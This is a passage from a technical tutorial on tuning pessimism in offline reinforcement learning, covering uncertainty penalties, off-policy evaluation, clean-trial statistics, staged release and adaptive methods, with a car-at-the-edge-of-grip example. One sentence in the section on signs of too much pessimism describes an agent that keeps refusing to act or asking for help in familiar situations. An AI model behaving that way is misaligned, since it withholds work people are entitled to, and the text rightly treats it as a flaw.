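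The assumption of normal errors matters even more. Under Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any error distribution with a known standard deviation, the same assurance requires $k = \sqrt{m/\delta - 1}$, or about 141. The calculation also needs correct standard errors, and a model that extends a rising line past the edge doesn't provide them.

A designer can instead start from a preference. Nauman and Cygan (2023), in *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents*, show that common pessimistic algorithms approximately maximise an exponential utility. Under this utility, an uncertain value is worth the same as a guaranteed payment of about

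$$\text{mean} + \beta \times \text{variance}$$

with a negative $\beta$ for a pessimist. If a designer would accept a guaranteed 8 in place of an option with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, then $\beta$ is −0.5.

This approximation breaks down near a catastrophic boundary. For an option worth 1 with probability 99% and −1,000 with probability 1%, it gives about −4,970, which is far worse than the worst possible outcome. The exact utility gives about −995.

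### Checking the penalty on held-out data and in simulators

Held-out data work well for ordinary prediction. Jiang and Xie give the example of a classifier tested on $n$ examples that played no part in its training. With probability $1-\delta$, its measured error rate is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true rate. For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is 1.4 percentage points.

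A designer can check lower bounds by comparing them with the average outcomes of groups of held-out records. If the averages fall below the bounds much more often than the confidence level and random variation in the outcomes would explain, the penalty is too small.

Testing the model on a random sample of the records mostly tests it on familiar actions. Withholding the most extreme tenth of recorded speeds is a harder test, because the model must extrapolate. But a straight line fitted to speeds up to 0.8 would predict the rewards between 0.8 and 0.9 very well, and so pass this test despite a cliff at 1.0.

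A designer who doesn't know where to put the edge in a simulator can build several simulators with different amounts of grip and use the smallest penalty that keeps the car on the road in all of them. Wendl and colleagues also used simulation to test different amounts of pessimism in SOOPER. Testing in simulators protects the real car only if the range of simulators includes something like the real road.

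### Estimating a policy's return from another policy's data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from data that an old policy produced. The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have produced more often. For $n$ episodes of $H$ steps, the estimate is

$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}{\pi_D(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}\right)\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t^i$$

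where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_D$ the old one. The estimate is unbiased if the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one might take.

An example is a log of 10,000 passes through the bend in which drivers chose a very high speed one time in a thousand. When this log is used to evaluate a new policy that always chooses that speed, those records get a weight of 1,000 and all others get zero, so the estimate depends on about ten passes. If one pass in a hundred at this speed ends in a crash worth −1,000 and the others earn 1, the policy's true value is about −9. But about 90% of such logs contain no crash at this speed, which makes the estimate close to 1, and a log with one crash gives an estimate of about −99.

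If no recorded driver chose the high speed, every weight is zero. The formula then returns zero, with no spread to suggest uncertainty. In the cliff walk, where each step gives a reward of −1, this score would be higher than that of any policy the data cover.

Because the method reweights whole episodes, the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the task. Jiang and Xie's error bound grows with $\sqrt{C^H/n}$, where $C$ is the largest ratio of the two policies' action probabilities. Even at $C = 1.1$, $C^H$ rises from 2.6 for ten steps to 117 for fifty. Some systems that make one-step decisions choose a few actions at random so that their logs can be used for evaluation, but a driver can't safely choose speeds at random near the limit of grip.

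Fitted Q-evaluation avoids this exponential growth by using bootstrapping to train a value function for the new policy. It still needs data on the states and actions that the new policy visits, and a model that can represent the values. If the same straight line is used to select and evaluate a setting past the edge, the evaluation will repeat the error that led to the selection.

### Signs of too little and too much pessimism

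An agent with too little pessimism typically predicts a much higher return than it earns. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, agents whose scores collapsed to 5 or less consistently had value estimates far above their actual performance. If an agent predicts a return of 12, and 25 test runs average 9 with a standard deviation of 5, the prediction is three standard errors too high. A pessimistic agent should usually earn more than it predicts, so even a close match can be a sign of too little pessimism.

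Before running the policy, a designer can also count the records similar to each action the policy would choose. If half of these actions have fewer similar records than 95% of held-out recorded actions do, the policy has moved to actions that the data covers poorly.

An agent that is too pessimistic often just imitates its dataset. Buckman and colleagues describe a dataset with a few expert demonstrations and many records of random behaviour. Enough random records ruin a policy that imitates the whole dataset, but an agent that penalises uncertainty keeps behaving much like the expert. A designer can therefore test for imitation by adding random records from a simulator and checking whether the policy gets worse. An overly pessimistic agent may also keep refusing to act or asking for help in situations it has met many times.

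Too much pessimism can also keep an agent from finding a better option. *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent with two actions, worth 0.1 and 1. Both estimates start at zero, and the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate. If it tries the worse action first, that action's estimate rises above zero and the agent never tries the better one. Comparing predicted and actual returns doesn't reveal the problem, because the agent comes to predict 0.1 and receives 0.1.

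Their remedy adds a bonus that shrinks with the number of times $N$ the agent has tried an action:

$$Q^+(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \frac{C}{(N(s,a)+1)^M}$$

$C$ sets the size of the bonus, and $M$ sets how fast it shrinks. With $C = 1$ and $M = 2$, if the agent has tried an action once and learned that it is worth 0.1, that action scores 0.35, while the untried action scores 1. The agent therefore tries the untried action next, which is the better one in this case, but a disastrous action would get the same bonus if it were untried.

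Nauman and Cygan use two policies. An optimistic policy collects data, and a pessimistic policy supplies the training targets and is the one they evaluate. The algorithm automatically adjusts the optimism to keep the two policies a set distance apart. On 30 simulated tasks, it learned faster and performed better than comparable methods with a single policy. This arrangement suits a simulator, where the optimistic policy can fail without causing harm.

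For an agent with a fixed dataset, the designer can list the options that have high estimates but large penalties, and investigate the best of them in a simulator or with a mentor. Comparing the agent with an unpenalised one in a simulator can also show how much performance the agent loses by being cautious, as it did in Buckman and colleagues' *Freeway* runs.

### Why a clean test proves little

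Suppose a policy has an unknown probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe in each trial, and $n$ independent trials contain none. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A hundred trials without a catastrophe are compatible with a catastrophe rate of 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if none ends in a catastrophe, or about 47,000 if one does.

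Even a crash rate of 1 in 10,000 passes may be too high. A fleet that takes the bend a million times at that rate would have about a hundred crashes. For a 95% chance of no crash in a million passes, the rate must be below about 1 in 20 million, and showing that takes nearly 60 million passes without a crash.

The trials must also be independent and resemble later use. If cars complete 30,000 passes in 30 days, and the danger depends on the weather, the number of days matters more than the number of passes. Thirty days without a failure are still consistent with dangerous weather on almost one day in ten.

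Testing many policies and keeping the best brings back the optimizer's curse. Suppose a designer tests twenty policies a thousand times each, and each has a true crash rate of 0.4%. Any one policy has a 1.8% chance of finishing without a crash, but the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is about 31%. The designer would then claim a crash rate below 0.3% for a policy whose true rate is 0.4%. Allowing for twenty candidates raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $6/n$. Alternatively, the designer can run a fresh set of trials on the chosen policy alone and apply the $3/n$ limit to those.

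Selection inflates estimated returns in the same way, and, as in the twenty-action example, the winner may be a policy with poor coverage.

### Releasing a policy in stages

A staged release starts with a large penalty, a few low-risk situations and a known-safe policy that can take over. The designer decides in advance how many clean trials to require each time before reducing the penalty or adding new situations. A crash or an unexpected rise in takeovers sends the system back to the previous stage.

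These stages still put the people involved in them at risk. If the true crash rate is 1 in 1,000, a stage of 3,000 passes has about a 95% chance of at least one crash. The stage protects later users by exposing the problem while fewer cars are on the road.

A working fallback can make testing more efficient. If at most one pass in a hundred needs a takeover, and at most one takeover in a hundred fails, the crash rate is at most 1 in 10,000 passes. Testers can provoke 300 takeovers on a test track and use a few thousand ordinary passes to estimate how often takeovers are needed. This assumes that the provoked takeovers are as difficult as real ones and that the system recognises every situation that needs one. A car that hits black ice at full speed may crash before the fallback can act.

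### The case against a fixed amount of pessimism

Gaskett's *Reinforcement Learning Under Circumstances Beyond Its Control* (2003) found that extreme worst-case learning did more harm than good. Gaskett proposed a compromise between the best and worst next actions:

$$y = r + \gamma\left[(1-\beta)\max_{a'}Q(s',a') + \beta\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary Q-learning, while at $\beta = 1$ the agent assumes that the worst action will follow at every step. Since a moving car can always swerve off the road, the agent then expects a crash from nearly every state and has little basis for choosing between them. Even a small $\beta$ can have a large effect. If the best next action is worth 0.9 and the worst −20, the average in brackets turns negative once $\beta$ exceeds about 4%.

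*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) objects to any policy that ignores what happens after deployment. In one example, an agent must leave a room through the only unlocked door of four, and a picture indicates which door is unlocked. If an agent with a fixed policy misreads the picture, it will push the same locked door forever, however pessimistic it is. If it reads 70% of pictures correctly, it leaves 70% of the time. An agent that remembers which doors failed can always leave within four tries.

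In another example, a driver can take a familiar main road or a side street that may be faster. A pessimist always takes the main road, while an adaptive driver tries the side street and turns back if it is blocked. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, averaged over the environments consistent with the data, the best fixed policy can do far worse than the best adaptive one.

Their algorithm, APE-V, trains several value networks and a policy that takes as input a weight $b_k$ for each network. The weights start out equal. After each step, the agent updates them by

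$$b_k \;\propto\; b_k\, e^{-\delta_k^2}$$

where $\delta_k$ is the difference between network $k$'s estimate and its one-step target. If three networks have errors of 0.1, 1 and 2, their weights become about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the policy mostly follows the network that predicted best.

When trained on data from 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79% of new mazes, while a pessimistic version solved 75%. With 200 training mazes, the rates were 31% and 23%. A wrong turn in these mazes wastes time but does not end the attempt. On D4RL, APE-V did only slightly better than pessimistic methods. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the small improvement to the datasets, which rarely leave several distinct strategies to choose between.

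Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, drops the uncertainty penalty altogether. It trains 100 models of the environment and draws one at random for each imagined run. Its policy has a memory and learns to maximise the average return over these runs. To limit overestimation, NEUBAY relies on long runs. After $H$ imagined steps, the training target is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j \hat r_{t+j+1} + \gamma^H Q(h_{t+H}, a_{t+H})$$

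where $\hat r$ is a predicted reward and $h$ the history so far. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a value estimate that is 100 too high adds 95 to the target after five steps, but only 8 after 256.

Each run stops when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. When Ni and colleagues made the runs stop much earlier, the average score on the D4RL running and hopping tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5. This is good evidence that long runs can replace a penalty in controlling overestimation from bootstrapping. But long runs can't correct the predicted rewards. If all 100 models predict that a rising reward keeps rising past the edge, they will agree and the run will continue.

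NEUBAY achieved the highest average score on 7 of 33 datasets. It averaged 80.1 on the D4RL running and hopping tasks, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method, and the gap was wider on the other three groups of tasks. It was among the best methods on 5 of 7 datasets with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. Careful operation near an edge produces data with narrow coverage. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

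In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to systems that continue learning after release. If offline training gives useful actions almost no probability, those actions may be hard to recover in later training. They propose judging a policy by its total return over several episodes, so that early experiments can raise the total by improving later episodes. They accept that some conservatism may be necessary, and that overestimation returns as an agent relaxes it.

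### Surviving the first mistake

The main reply to these proposals is that an agent can adapt only if it survives its first mistake. A version of a bandit problem from the NEUBAY experiments shows how much this matters. An agent chooses 100 times between a known option, which has a 50% chance of paying 1, and an option it has never tried. A pessimist always takes the known option and earns about 50. An adaptive agent could try the unknown option ten times and then stick with the better one. It earns about 47 if the unknown option pays 20% of the time and about 80 if it pays 80% of the time. If both cases are equally likely, it earns 63.5 on average.

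Now suppose that the first try, with probability $q$, loses 1,000 and ends the task. Trying the unknown option is then worthwhile only if $q$ is below about 1.3%. An agent with the right beliefs would refuse a larger risk without any added pessimism. But training models only on the known option doesn't teach them to predict a loss of 1,000, so their average prediction could still favour trying the unknown one.

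It can therefore make sense to adapt in some actions and stay cautious in others. A driver can explore a side street that has room to turn round, and still keep a fixed margin below the speed at which the tyres lose grip. Adapting can also help near a catastrophic boundary if a warning comes early enough, such as when the tyres squeal while the driver can still slow down.

### A short checklist

1. List the irreversible outcomes, their approximate cost and the number of times the policy will run.
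2. Calculate a starting penalty from the acceptable risk and the number of options, and note which errors the uncertainty estimate leaves out.
3. Check the lower bounds on held-out data, including a withheld range of extreme actions.
4. Count the records near the policy's preferred actions, and distrust off-policy estimates where there are few.
5. Compare the policy with imitation and with an unpenalised agent in simulators that place the edge at different points.
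6. Retest the chosen policy on fresh data, and apply the $3/n$ limit to clean trials.
7. Release it in stages, with a fallback that can recover from any state the policy may reach.
8. Allow the agent to experiment only where it can recover from a mistake.
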